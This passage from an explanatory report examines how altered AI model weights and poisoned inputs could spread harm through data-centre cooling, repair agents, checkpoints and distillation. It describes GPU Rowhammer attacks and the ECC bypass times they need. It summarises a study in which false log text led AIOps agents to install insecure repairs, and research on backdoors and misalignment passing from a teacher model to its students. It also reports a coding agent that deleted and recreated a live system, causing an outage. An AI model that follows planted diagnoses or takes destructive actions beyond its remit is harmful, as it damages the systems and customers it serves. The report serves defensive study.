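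Rowhammer can flip bits in HBM cells. In GPUHammer, Lin and colleagues cite experiments with special test equipment in which bits in HBM2 chips flipped after around 20,000 activations. The A100's memory chips have built-in ECC, which corrects single flips before a program can see them, so the test on the A100 could have caused flips that nobody noticed.

ITdaily's *Nvidia GPUs Vulnerable to Bitflip Attack; Enabling ECC Helps* reported that newer GPUs with HBM or GDDR7 "currently appear immune" because of better error correction. That claim was too strong even in 2025, and GPUThor has since shown how several flips can get past ECC on GDDR6. Data-centre GPUs from the A100 onwards can, however, confine an uncorrectable error to the program that ran into it, so a double flip need not crash other tenants' programs.

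No one has yet publicly demonstrated a Rowhammer attack on a model running on an HBM GPU. The operator of an H100 service can reasonably worry more about stolen credentials or a compromised host than about Rowhammer, but the operator of a shared A6000 has reason to take it seriously.

### How cloud practices limit the attack

How a cloud company divides its GPUs among tenants can matter as much as the type of memory. To flip bits in another tenant's weights, an attacker needs both tenants' data to be in the same memory bank at the same time.

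Time-slicing makes this possible because customers take turns on the whole GPU, and their data can stay in its memory between turns. The default turn of 250 milliseconds is long enough for an attacker to flip bits.

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature instead divides the memory so that different customers' data never share a bank. Lin and colleagues write that this prevents GPUHammer's attack on other customers. NVIDIA's confidential computing also prevents the attack, because it gives each protected virtual machine one or more whole GPUs.

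Giving each customer a whole GPU, with or without confidential computing, has the same benefit. The next customer to rent the card faces little risk from earlier flips, because loading a model writes new values into the memory. The attacker also no longer has access to the card, although its weak cells remain.

Exclusive use of a GPU does not by itself protect the host from the attacks that corrupt page tables, and the possible harm depends on what else runs on the host. A cloud company that gives a virtual machine direct use of a GPU normally relies on the IOMMU to keep the GPU within that machine's memory. The NVIDIA driver also runs inside the virtual machine, so an attack like GPUBreach would probably give the customer only the administrator rights they already have. On a server where many users' programs share one operating system, the same attack could reach all of those programs and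 any model in the host's memory.

Renting by the hour is a weaker barrier. On a card without ECC, GPUThor needs only about a minute, so an attacker could finish well within the hour. With ECC on, the search takes four days, and short rentals offer more protection. Weak cells differ from card to card, so an attacker who gets a different GPU each time would have to start again. An attacker who can keep the same card for a week would not have this problem.

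Cloud companies also decide whether ECC is on, or let their customers decide. It is off by default on GDDR6 workstation cards because the check bits take up about 6% of the memory and the extra work slows the GPU down. In GPUHammer's tests on the A6000, machine-learning programs ran 3% to 10% slower with ECC on. According to the same paper, Amazon's and Google's clouds let customers switch ECC off in their virtual machines, which makes programs faster but removes the protection against single bit flips.

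### NVIDIA's guidance

After GPUHammer, NVIDIA advised customers in July 2025 to turn on ECC. ITdaily lists the GPUs that the advice covers, including the A100, H100, H200 and B200, under the heading "Vulnerable GPUs", but the GPUHammer researchers had found bit flips only on the A6000.

The advice was sound at the time, since ECC stopped every Rowhammer attack on GPUs then known. The Toronto group reported GPUThor to NVIDIA on 29 April 2026, and NVIDIA issued another security notice on 21 August, four days before the paper came out.

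Turning on ECC is still worthwhile. It stops attacks that depend on single bit flips, and on the A6000 it raised the time GPUThor needs from about a minute to about four days. During those days the attack is also likely to cause many corrected errors, which an administrator can look for. However, Lin and colleagues found that the card's count of corrected errors largely stops rising after a few thousand, so an attack may still be running after the count levels off.

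An operator of GDDR6 cards should also turn on the IOMMU, keep the driver up to date and avoid time-slicing between customers who don't trust each other. These measures block particular attack routes but don't make the memory less prone to bit flips. For that, Lin et al. and Hu et al. recommend better hardware defences, such as memory that counts the activations of each row and refreshes the neighbouring rows before their bits flip. A software update cannot add this to existing cards, so they will depend on the other measures for as long as they stay in service.

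## Which AI models help to run data centres

How much harm an altered model can do depends on what it controls. In data centres, some AI models set fan speeds and water valves without a person approving each change, while others suggest repairs or write code that engineers then install. Operators limit what these models can do, but some of those limits are learned in training and stored in the model's weights. An attacker who alters the weights can remove these limits, but not the ones enforced by separate equipment or by a person.

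### Google's cooling control

Cooling typically uses 30% to 40% of a large data centre's energy, according to Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Google began using AI to reduce this in 2016, with a system that recommended settings for its staff to apply. Its operators found this too much work and asked for a system that could act by itself. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe the result, which by then controlled the cooling in several Google data centres:

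1. Every five minutes, the system collects readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The system discards any combination that breaks its safety rules or whose effects it cannot predict confidently, then picks the one that should use the least energy.
4. The data centre's own control system checks the chosen settings against a separate set of limits before applying them.

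Operators could turn off the AI at any time, and the older rule-based controls would take over. Those controls also took over automatically if the AI broke a safety rule. Nine months after launch, each unit of cooling used about 30% less energy than it had historically, compared with 12% less at the start. Google kept the AI within a narrow range of settings and accepted smaller savings as a result.

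Step 3 depends on the model's weights, and step 4 does not. The details are clearer in a later paper by Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, whose algorithm is "similar to the one used" in Google's data centres. They tested it at a university and a mixed-use commercial building, where it cut energy use by about 9% and 13%. Its networks take 50 measurements and 12 proposed settings, and make 25 predictions: one for energy use and 24 for quantities that have to stay within limits. Where the limit is a maximum, the software keeps a proposed action only if:

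predicted value + (α × uncertainty) ≤ limit

The uncertainty is how much several separately trained networks disagree, and α sets how cautious the software is. Suppose the cooling water must stay below 10°C, α is 2 and the uncertainty is 0.3°C. An action with a predicted temperature of 9.0°C scores 9.6 and passes, while one with a predicted temperature of 9.6°C scores 10.2 and fails. An attacker who altered the weights so that the networks predicted 9.0°C for the second action would make it pass.

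The attacker would have to alter most of the networks in the same way, since changing only one would make their predictions differ more and raise the uncertainty. The software also retrains the networks every day on all the data collected so far. If it trains them from scratch, the altered weights would last a day at most. As a final protection, the building's management system runs its own safety checks and can change a command before it reaches the equipment.

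It is unclear whether AI still controls Google's cooling. Data Centre Magazine (2026), a trade publication, says the system is currently in use across all of Google's data centres. Google's own recent publications don't confirm this. The passages on efficiency and cooling in *AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)* (Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) don't mention AI-run cooling, and neither does Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society*, though Google may not have thought the system worth mentioning. The second publication reports that in 2025 Google's data centres used 9 units of energy on cooling and other overheads for every 100 units used for computing, compared with 54 in the survey average it cites. That low figure could be due as much to the design of the buildings as to AI.

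The magazine also credits the system with a 40% cut in cooling energy, but that figure comes from the 2016 system, which only gave recommendations. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) gives the figure as "up to" 40%. Critics objected that nobody had peer-reviewed or reproduced the result, according to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026). Uptime warns that savings from different sites are often not comparable.

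### Cooling and power at other operators

The evidence of current use is better for Meta. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a pilot that began in 2021 at one of its data-centre regions. The model takes as input the temperature of the air outside and around the servers and the power the servers are using, then sets how much air the supply fans deliver. Meta trained it in a simulator because a mistake during training in a real building could overheat the servers. In the pilot, it reduced the fans' energy use by an average of 20% and water use by 4%.

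By August 2026 Meta had extended the approach to its air-cooled data centres, according to Meta's *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026). But most of its newest AI data centres pump liquid coolant directly through the servers. In 2024 Meta planned to use the approach when designing its AI data centres, but the 2026 article doesn't say that a learned model runs their liquid cooling.

Meta's model controls only the airflow. Conventional controls handle temperature and humidity, and the air supply is meant to stay between 18°C and 30°C. Meta's 2024 post describes the model as having learned to keep temperatures safe, but does not describe a separate check on each airflow command. Meta may well have such a check, and it would matter a great deal if someone altered the weights.

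Zhan and colleagues explain how a model learns such a limit. Their model controls the fans and water valves of the air-cooling units in a large commercial data centre, using about 80 measurements that it receives every two to five minutes. In training, it tries to maximise a reward, and the reward falls when the fans run faster or the air gets too hot:

- The fan penalty grows with the cube of the fan's speed, as the fan's power use does. Slowing a fan by 10% therefore reduces the penalty by 27%, because 0.9³ is 0.729.
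- The heat penalty for each sensor is ln(1 + eˣ), where x is the number of degrees above the temperature limit. Two degrees below the limit it is 0.13, at the limit it is 0.69 and two degrees above it is 2.13.

Each penalty also has a weighting that sets how much it counts. The model learns to slow the fans when the air is cool and to speed them up as the temperature approaches the limit. In 2,000 hours of tests it used 14% to 21% less energy and never broke a safety limit. This is good evidence that the original weights were safe. But the penalties apply during training, so someone who later altered the weights could remove the caution the model had learned. The operator would still need an independent temperature cut-off.

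Zhan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most data centres still used conventional controllers that people tune by hand. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) adds that operators of the largest supercomputers would be reluctant to trust an optimiser they cannot inspect.

There is less evidence of AI controlling the power supply. By early 2026 Google had agreed with utilities to make one gigawatt of its demand flexible, which means reducing or delaying some computing when the grid is short of power. Vahdat and colleagues say the newer agreements target machine-learning work, but do not say whether a learned model chooses which jobs to delay.

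### Scheduling rules and other code written with AI

Some AI improves a data centre without running in it. Google's Borg software assigns computing jobs to machines, and since about 2024 it has used a rule that an AI system discovered. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide.

VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* explains that the gain comes from using "stranded" resources. A machine might have half its processor cores free but no memory left, so it cannot take another job. Better combinations of jobs leave fewer machines in that position.

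AlphaEvolve found the rule Borg uses to assign jobs by having Google's Gemini models propose programs, scoring each one with automated tests, and using the best as starting points for further proposals. The rule is ordinary code that engineers can read and that runs without Gemini, so altering Gemini's weights today would not affect how Borg assigns jobs. An attacker who altered the weights of Meta's airflow model, however, could change the fan speeds within minutes.

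But if someone tampered with a model before it wrote a piece of code, restoring the model's original weights would not repair the code. The automated tests measure only what engineers chose to measure, so they would give a slow program a low score but might not detect a hidden security flaw. Engineers would have to find the flaw by reading the code or running separate security tests.

This matters more as operators use such tools more widely. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the system of that name as a core part of the company's infrastructure work. It has improved the rules for what to keep in fast temporary storage and cut by 20% the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes. Google also regularly uses it to help design its own AI chips, where a flaw would be much harder to fix after manufacture. In the 2025 example, a proposed circuit change had to pass strict checks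 that the circuit still gave correct results. In July, Beyer (2026) announced that Google Cloud customers can now use AlphaEvolve on their own code.

### Forecasts and failure prediction

Forecasting models predict how much computing customers will need, which helps an operator decide how many machines to keep running. Researchers have compared many such models on records from real computing clusters. However, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that studies rarely measure whether a more accurate forecast saves energy. A model's accuracy is also a poor guide to how much control it has over the machines. An attacker gains much less by altering a model whose forecasts an engineer reads once a month than by altering one that automatically switches machines on and off.

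Models that predict hardware failures raise the same issue. They typically use error counts, temperatures and age to estimate how likely a disk or memory module is to fail, so that the operator can move work off it in time. An altered model could miss failing parts or flag healthy ones as failing. A fixed cap on how many machines software can take out of service at once would limit the harm from false alarms, regardless of the model's weights. Some fault detection needs no learned model. For example, the A6000 graphics card in the GPUThor experiments marks itself as faulty after a set number of memory errors, and altering an AI model would not change that rule.

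### Security monitoring

Security teams have long used software to search logs for signs of a break-in. Cloud companies now sell AI agents that do more of the teams' work. Google Cloud (2026) announced agents that detect threats, write new detection rules and fix problems. It describes the combined product as "autonomous protection" for customers' code and running systems, including those on other companies' clouds.

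This is a vendor's announcement, so it is better evidence of what Google sells than of how much authority its customers give the agents. That authority matters because an altered agent that only raises alerts could hide an intrusion, but one that can also make repairs could change the systems it is supposed to protect. A customer could limit the damage by keeping some fixed detection rules and requiring a person to approve repairs.

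### Agents that diagnose and repair faults

AIOps agents are language models that investigate faults in computer systems. They read telemetry, the records that a system produces about itself, such as error logs, processor use and the path of each request. Some only report what they find. In *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data*, Schneier (2025) gives the example of Cisco's chat interface, which lets administrators ask about system performance. He adds that some tools can also apply fixes automatically.

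In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (August 2025), Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues tested whether an outsider could trick these agents into harmful repairs. The attacker, who has no account on the target system, sends faulty requests to its public website. The site logs the errors along with some of the attacker's text, which gives a false explanation for them and recommends a repair. The errors also trigger an alert, which prompts the agent to investigate and leads it to the logs.

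The repairs would have made the system easier to attack. One installed software from an untrusted source, another replaced a program with an older version that had known flaws, and the third weakened a security setting. The researchers tested two kinds of agent, each with two OpenAI models, on three sample applications. They ran every combination five times, for 180 trials in all.

The agents adopted the attacker's repair in about 90% of trials:

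| What varied | Success rate of the attack |
|---|---|
| Social network application | 97% |
| Online shop | 92% |
| Hotel booking application | 82% |
| Agents using GPT-4o | 96% |
| Agents using GPT-4.1 | 84% |

The hotel application was harder to attack because it recorded only the web addresses that visitors requested, which garbled the attacker's text. A false but plausible diagnosis was much more effective than a direct instruction. When Pasquini and colleagues replaced the diagnosis with ten standard prompt injections, none worked, and the agents identified the text as malicious in just over half of the runs.

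An attack counted as successful if the agent's proposed repair matched the attacker's. Another AI model judged whether they matched, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 cases they checked by hand. The agents could run commands on the servers, but these were test systems, and a real operator might have blocked the repair. The newer of the two models was harder to fool, and both are old by the standards of late 2026, so the success rate against current agents could be considerably lower.

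This study shows how much the harm from an attack depends on the agent's authority. The attacker had no access to the servers, but the agent did, so a wrong diagnosis was enough to make the agent use that access to harm the system. An agent with altered weights would have the same access and could choose a harmful repair without any false logs. The study did not involve altered weights, however, and it does not indicate how hard it would be to make an agent harmful by altering them.

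Pasquini and colleagues built a filter, AIOpsShield, that removes text supplied by outsiders from telemetry before an agent reads it. The filter stopped their attack without making the agents perform worse. It would not protect against altered weights, which could make an agent recommend the wrong repair even after reading accurate logs.

Human approval would help against both if the reviewer can recognise a bad repair, but that may be difficult. In some trials, the agent supported the attacker's false explanation with accurate details the attacker had not supplied, such as the exact version of the web server. Pasquini and colleagues warn that these details could make a false diagnosis more convincing to a reviewer.

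### The outages at Amazon Web Services

Coding agents can also change systems that customers are using. In early 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's AI tools had contributed to at least two outages at its cloud division, AWS. In the main incident in mid-December 2025, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, fix a problem by itself. The agent decided to "delete and recreate" the system it was working on, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, and the outage lasted 13 hours.

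TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that the newspaper's account came from four unnamed people. One of them called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". The Decoder adds that the tools reportedly had the same permissions as a human operator, and that AWS did not then require a second person to review such changes.

Amazon rejected the report. It blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, and only in one of AWS's 39 regions. Amazon received no customer enquiries about it. An AWS spokesperson said Kiro asks for permission before taking any action unless the user changes that setting, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*.

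Amazon also called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". It had earlier said that the second incident did not involve a customer-facing AWS service. Both statements could be true if something went wrong but AWS customers never noticed, although Amazon didn't explain this in its public reply.

Amazon accepts that AI tools were involved in the December outage, but calls this a coincidence and says that someone had set up the access permissions wrongly. The dispute is mostly about whether to blame the agent for its decision or the people who gave it the power to carry that decision out. The permissions matter more for weight tampering, because an agent with altered weights would have the same ones. Nothing in either account suggests that anyone had altered the agent's weights.

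Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, the ones customers use. This control is separate from the model, but a reviewer checking many changes could still miss a subtle flaw. Reviewers may have many changes to check, since Amazon's leadership wanted 80% of its developers to use AI tools every week, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

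Automation can cause serious trouble even without AI. Engadget also describes a much larger AWS outage in October 2025, which disrupted Snapchat, Venmo and other services for 15 hours. Amazon attributed it to a bug in its automation software.

### Which limits would survive altered weights

The table compares the systems whose powers are best documented. A limit in the last column helps only if the operator has turned it on and the attacker has not also gained control of it.

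| System | What it can change | Limit that does not depend on its weights |
|---|---|---|
| Google's cooling control, as of 2018 | Settings of cooling equipment | The local control system's own limits, and operators who can switch the AI off |
| Meta's airflow model | The amount of air the fans supply | Separate controls for temperature and humidity |
| Borg's scheduling rule | Where computing jobs run | The rule is fixed code, with no weights to alter |
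| AIOps agents | Software and settings on servers, if they have permission | Approval by a person, where the operator requires it |
| Kiro at AWS | Whatever the engineer's permissions allow | Requests for authorisation, access controls and peer review |

An attacker may be able to disable the outer limits directly. Zaltzman, a researcher at the security company Claroty, found vulnerabilities in a widely used controller for data-centre chillers, compressors and air conditioning. His team also found a way to take over a popular backup power supply and shut down servers remotely. Neither attack involves AI. An attacker who controls the cooling system can overheat the servers, and can also disable the checks that an operator relies on to contain an altered model.

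## How one altered model can affect many services

Independent temperature limits and human approval can contain a model that runs one cooling system or repairs one group of servers. But operators run many copies of a model and connect them to other systems, so one alteration can spread in four ways:

- Copying: many replicas load their weights from the same checkpoint.
- Authority: software acts on the model's output without waiting for a person.
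- Dependence: other services need the one that the altered model has disrupted.
- Descent: developers train new models on the altered model's output, and the new models may inherit its behaviour.

### How many requests an alteration reaches

Suppose each replica of a model answers 50 requests a second. An attacker who alters one replica for an hour affects 50 × 3,600 = 180,000 requests. If the attacker instead alters the checkpoint, and 200 replicas run from it for a day, the attack affects 200 × 50 × 86,400 = 864 million requests. These figures are illustrative, but they show how much the effect can depend on whether the attacker alters one replica or the checkpoint that many replicas load.

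| Where the attacker makes the change | Which copies receive it | Illustrative reach |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory of one replica | That replica, until it reloads | 180,000 requests in an hour |
| Checkpoint in a storage bucket | Every replica that loads the altered file | 864 million requests in a day, with 200 replicas |
| Base model that several customised models share | Every model built on that copy | The combined traffic of those models |
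| Public repository | Every organisation that downloads the altered copy | Depends on the number of downloads and how people use them |

An altered model may harm only a small share of the requests it handles. If an attacker plants one false answer and one request in 100,000 triggers it, the single replica gives about two false answers in one hour, while the altered checkpoint produces 8,640 in one day. An attacker who wants to mislead many people about one subject therefore has a strong reason to alter the checkpoint.

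Altering the checkpoint also makes the false answer look more reliable. If all 200 replicas of a model share the altered weights, repeating the question seems to confirm the false answer, whereas if only one replica were altered, a user who asked again would probably reach a good one and get a different answer.

### Why a backup can fail at the same time

Operators often keep a second system in case the first fails. This works well if the two fail for unrelated reasons. A common-cause failure disables both at once because they share a faulty part, such as a power supply, a driver or a checkpoint.

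Reliability engineers estimate this risk with the beta-factor model. For two systems that each fail with probability p, it gives:

P(both fail) = bp + ((1 − b)p)²

Here b is the share of each system's failures that come from a shared cause. The first term is the chance of a shared failure, and the second is the chance that both systems fail separately.

If p = 0.01 and b = 0.1, the shared term is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and the separate term is 0.009² = 0.000081. Together they give about 0.00108, compared with 0.0001 for two fully independent systems. Sharing a tenth of the causes therefore makes a double failure almost 11 times as likely. Even b = 0.01 nearly doubles the risk, to about 0.0002.

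If every failure comes from the shared part, b is 1 and the chance of losing both systems is 0.01, so the backup adds no protection. Similarly, a second replica doesn't protect against an altered checkpoint, although it still protects against a broken server. If one AI agent proposes a repair and another checks it, but both run on the same altered model, the checker may approve repairs it should reject.

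Engineers normally estimate b from records of past failures, but there are no such records for weight tampering. An attacker can also choose to target the shared part. The formula therefore cannot give the probability of an attack, although it is useful for comparing designs.

### The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

On 18 November 2025, a faulty file for a machine-learning system at Cloudflare led to a common-cause failure across much of the internet. Cloudflare carries traffic for other companies' websites and protects them from attacks. One of its products uses a model to score every request by how likely it is to come from a bot. The model relies on a "feature file", which lists the traits it considers. Cloudflare regenerates this file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network so that the model can keep up with new kinds of bot.

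According to the account Cloudflare (2025) published on the day of the outage, its engineers changed the permissions on a database at 11:05 UTC. The query that builds the feature file then began to return duplicate entries. The file normally listed about 60 features, and Cloudflare's traffic-handling software had room for 200. The duplicates pushed the file past that limit, and the software crashed. Customers' traffic was failing within 25 minutes of the database change, and the outage affected X, OpenAI, Anthropic and many other services, according to ThousandEyes (2025), a network-monitoring company.

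An older version of the software, which some customers were still using, did not crash, but the fault caused it to give every request a bot score of zero. Customers with rules to block bots would have turned away large numbers of real visitors.

Finding the cause took hours. Only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so some files were good and others bad. The network kept recovering and failing again, and engineers suspected an attack. An automated test had detected the problem at 11:31, but Cloudflare did not stop producing the faulty files until 14:24. It then sent out an earlier version of the file, and most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30. Other Cloudflare products that relied on the same software had also failed, including the login check for the control panel where customers change their settings.

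The outage was an accident and involved no altered weights, but it is good evidence that one bad file for a machine-learning system can disrupt a worldwide network within minutes. Altered weights would probably spread more slowly, because operators replace a large language model's weights much less often than every five minutes.

It also makes weight tampering look easier to notice than it would be. The feature file caused a crash because it was too long, but a checkpoint's weights can be edited without changing its size. The zero scores are a closer parallel, since the older software kept running and gave wrong results.

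### The AWS outage of October 2025

A month earlier, the AWS outage that disrupted Snapchat and Venmo had shown how far a fault can spread through services that depend on one another. It began in the company's Northern Virginia region with DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS products use. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to the software that maintains DynamoDB's entry in DNS, the system that translates domain names into IP addresses.

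Several copies of a program keep that entry up to date. One copy fell behind and replaced a new list of addresses with an old one. Another copy was clearing out old lists at the time and deleted that old one, which left the entry empty. The automation could not repair the damage, so engineers repaired it by hand.

Customers could not reliably connect to DynamoDB from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October until about 2:40 a.m. The knock-on effects lasted much longer:

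- EC2, which rents out virtual servers, uses DynamoDB to keep track of its physical machines. It lost track of so many that it could not catch up when the database returned. New servers did not start normally again until 1:50 p.m., 14 hours after the outage began.
- Some of the new servers that did start had no working network connection for a while. This confused the health checks on AWS's load balancers, which share traffic among servers, and automation took working equipment out of service.
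- Amazon Connect, which companies use to run call centres, relied on those load balancers. Some callers heard a busy tone or silence.

SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025) reported that users of ChatGPT, Disney+ and Perplexity also lost access. The trade news site PPC Land counted 142 affected services.

The load balancer fault got worse because software had the authority to act automatically on false reports. Health checks wrongly reported some working equipment as faulty, and other software responded by removing capacity. Engineers restored that capacity by turning off the automatic response. AWS is now adding a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove this way, similar to the cap that would contain an altered failure-prediction model.

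AWS had designed its support site to bypass an internal account system if that system stopped responding. During the outage, the system kept responding but returned invalid data, and the site blocked legitimate customers. A backup that takes over only when a model stops responding would have the same weakness, because an altered model usually keeps responding.

The damage did not affect servers that were already running, and customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies. A few failures did spread to other regions. For about an hour and a half, some users worldwide could not run queries on Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, because a defect made it rely on a login service in Virginia.

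This was also an accident and involved no altered AI model. It supports the claim that one service's failure can disrupt many others, but it is not evidence of how likely a weight attack is to cause the first failure.

### Models trained on an altered model's output

Developers often train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. This method, called distillation, can produce a smaller model that is cheaper to run. If someone has altered the teacher so that it gives false answers, the student can learn them from the training text. A developer who spots the false answers can filter them out before training the student.

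Some traits can get past such a filter. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the basic experiment:

1. Researchers instruct the teacher to love owls, then ask it to continue lists of random-looking numbers.
2. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
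3. They train a student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal, and it often names the owl.

Cloud and colleagues concluded that number lists pass on a trait only if the teacher and student started from the same base model. Later results mostly agree that a shared base model matters a great deal. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of three animal preferences between a Qwen model and an OLMo model in either direction.

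However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found some transfer between different models. Most of the tests used Pythia models with only 160 million weights. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of runs produced a stronger preference than any control run, and the median increase in those runs was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared base model, but the effect is usually tiny without one.

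Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA, a common way to customise a model by training a small adapter. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and it also depended on the system prompt. One student model named the wolf in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt.

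Feng and colleagues dispute part of this after tuning the training speed separately for each method. When trained on about 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that favoured cats, a student model with the smallest adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student that had all its weights trained. But they also found that more data strengthens the effect and can make it appear without an adapter. Tang and colleagues also produced it in a small model without an adapter. The effect therefore seems real, but easy to miss or to lose by changing the training set-up.

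A preference for cats is harmless, and in many of these experiments the teacher got it from an instruction, which left its weights unchanged. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to weight tampering in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*. They trained teachers to give harmful answers, then used those teachers to train students that started from the same original model. The students' training questions were harmless, and another AI model removed any harmful answers before training.

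With Llama-3.1-8B, the teachers gave harmful but coherent answers to 83.3% of test questions, while the original model did so for 6.7%. The rate was 57.6% for students trained on the teachers' filtered text and 71.5% for students trained to match the teachers' probabilities for each next word. Training on maths problems passed on much less of the behaviour, with rates of 25.6% and 31.8% for the two methods. Training with a well-behaved teacher brought the students back close to their original behaviour.

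Backdoors are harder to pass on from a teacher model to the student models trained on its outputs. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026), the teachers refused almost every request that contained a trigger. Students trained on the teachers' ordinary text refused at most 3% of such requests. Students that learned to match the teachers' probabilities on everyday instructions refused between 19% and 85.5%, even though they had seen no examples of the backdoor.

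A student can also learn a backdoor directly if its training questions contain the trigger. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) found that the teacher added little to what students learned from such questions in Llama and Gemma models, but was essential in Qwen models. An attacker who has altered only the teacher's weights may have no control over those questions.

An alteration is therefore most plausibly passed from teacher to student inside a single company, which can train students from the same base model and has access to the teacher's full output probabilities. Models trained by outside customers, who see only the teacher's text, would probably inherit less of the alteration, especially if they start from a different base model. None of these experiments began with a flipped bit or an edit like ROME, so it is uncertain how well a very small alteration would pass to a student. If it did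 pass, restoring the teacher's weights would not remove it from the student.

### Concentration among suppliers

The fewer suppliers an industry has, the more services are likely to share a faulty part. Jackson and Hogg (2025), in *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, a background note for the OECD, list six concentrated parts of the AI supply chain:

| Part of the supply chain | Leading companies | Reported global share |
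|---|---|---|
| Advanced chip-making machines | ASML | Over 80% |
| Manufacture of advanced AI chips | TSMC | Over 80% |
| GPUs for AI | NVIDIA | Over 80% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Over 60% together |
| Cloud services | AWS, Google and Microsoft | Over 60% together |
| Chip-design software | Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens | Over 60% together |

The OECD has not formally defined these markets, so the shares are approximate. A later OECD brief, *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), gives 2023 shares of 74% for the three largest cloud companies and 90% for NVIDIA in GPUs.

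Model repositories are harder to measure because the number of repositories on Hugging Face does not show how many companies run models from the site or how many download them more than once.

A single fault at a cloud company with a large market share may not reach every customer. Most of the AWS outage stayed within one region, and altering a checkpoint in one customer's storage doesn't alter anyone else's. A flaw in NVIDIA's GPU driver is a better example of a fault that could reach many customers, since servers at competing cloud companies could all have it.

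According to the OECD, the number of companies and other organisations developing language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. This growing variety is a reason to doubt that everyone will soon depend on one set of weights. The argument would be stronger with figures on usage, because most customers could still be using models from a few of the 47.

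### What limits the spread

In the earlier example, an operator that first loads a new checkpoint on two of its 200 replicas and watches them for a day exposes 8.64 million requests to it, instead of 864 million. Such a staged rollout works well against an alteration that visibly damages the model, but it is much less useful against a backdoor, which may stay hidden until every replica has the new weights.

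An attacker may also be able to avoid the rollout by overwriting the file of a version the operator has already approved. Replicas would then load the altered weights whenever they restart. To catch this, the operator would have to check the file at every load, as well as at each new release.

Using different models for the main system and its backup lowers b in the beta-factor formula. The benefit is smaller if both are customised versions of one base model, or if they run on the same host, where one attacker could alter both. Simple fallback rules, like the older controls behind Google's cooling system, have no weights to alter. But the mechanism that switches to them must respond to wrong answers as well as missing ones, as the failure of AWS's support site showed.

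Physical limits can hold even when all the software is wrong. For example, if an altered model gives servers extra work, that alone should not overheat a data centre as long as the site stays within its power limit. Almost all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, so operators usually build enough cooling to match the site's maximum power supply.

*Heat Behind the Meter*, a 2021 study by Shao, Islam and Ren, describes an attack on small data centres where several customers keep their own servers. The attacker hides batteries inside its servers, so the servers can use more power and give off more heat than the operator's meters record.

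The simulated site had 40 servers and 8 kW each of power and cooling. The attacker rented a tenth of the capacity and used batteries to add 3 kW of hidden heat. An emergency began about three minutes later, and the operator's system cut the servers' power use. But the batteries kept adding heat, and the air entering the servers passed 45°C, the point at which the site shuts down. With a weaker attack of 1 kW, repeated at busy times, the site spent more than 3% of the year in an emergency.

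Shao and colleagues write that operators could detect these attacks fairly easily, for instance by measuring airflow, and that attacking a larger site would require more resources. In their simulation, the hidden heat was 37.5% of the site's capacity. In a 100-megawatt data centre, that share would be 37.5 megawatts, which nobody could hide in a few servers. An attacker who has only altered a model's weights also cannot install the batteries these attacks need.

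One of two gaps in this protection is that many operators allocate their servers more power in total than the site can supply, because the servers rarely all run at full load together. Shao and colleagues cite an average over-allocation of 47% at Facebook. An altered scheduling model that made all the servers busy at once could push the site over its power limit, and the operator would have to slow them down or risk an outage.

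The other gap is the cooling system. An altered model that controls it can overheat the servers by reducing the cooling, without adding any heat, and temperatures rise very quickly when cooling fails. An automatic shutdown at 45°C would still protect the servers from permanent damage, but it would stop every service running on them.

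## Short-term and long-term harms

An overheated data centre can be running again within hours, but harm from an altered model can last after its weights are repaired. Several organisations have tried to classify these harms. They relied on judgement, published experiments and imagined scenarios because they had no confirmed attack on a deployed model's weights to study.

### How published analyses rate the harm

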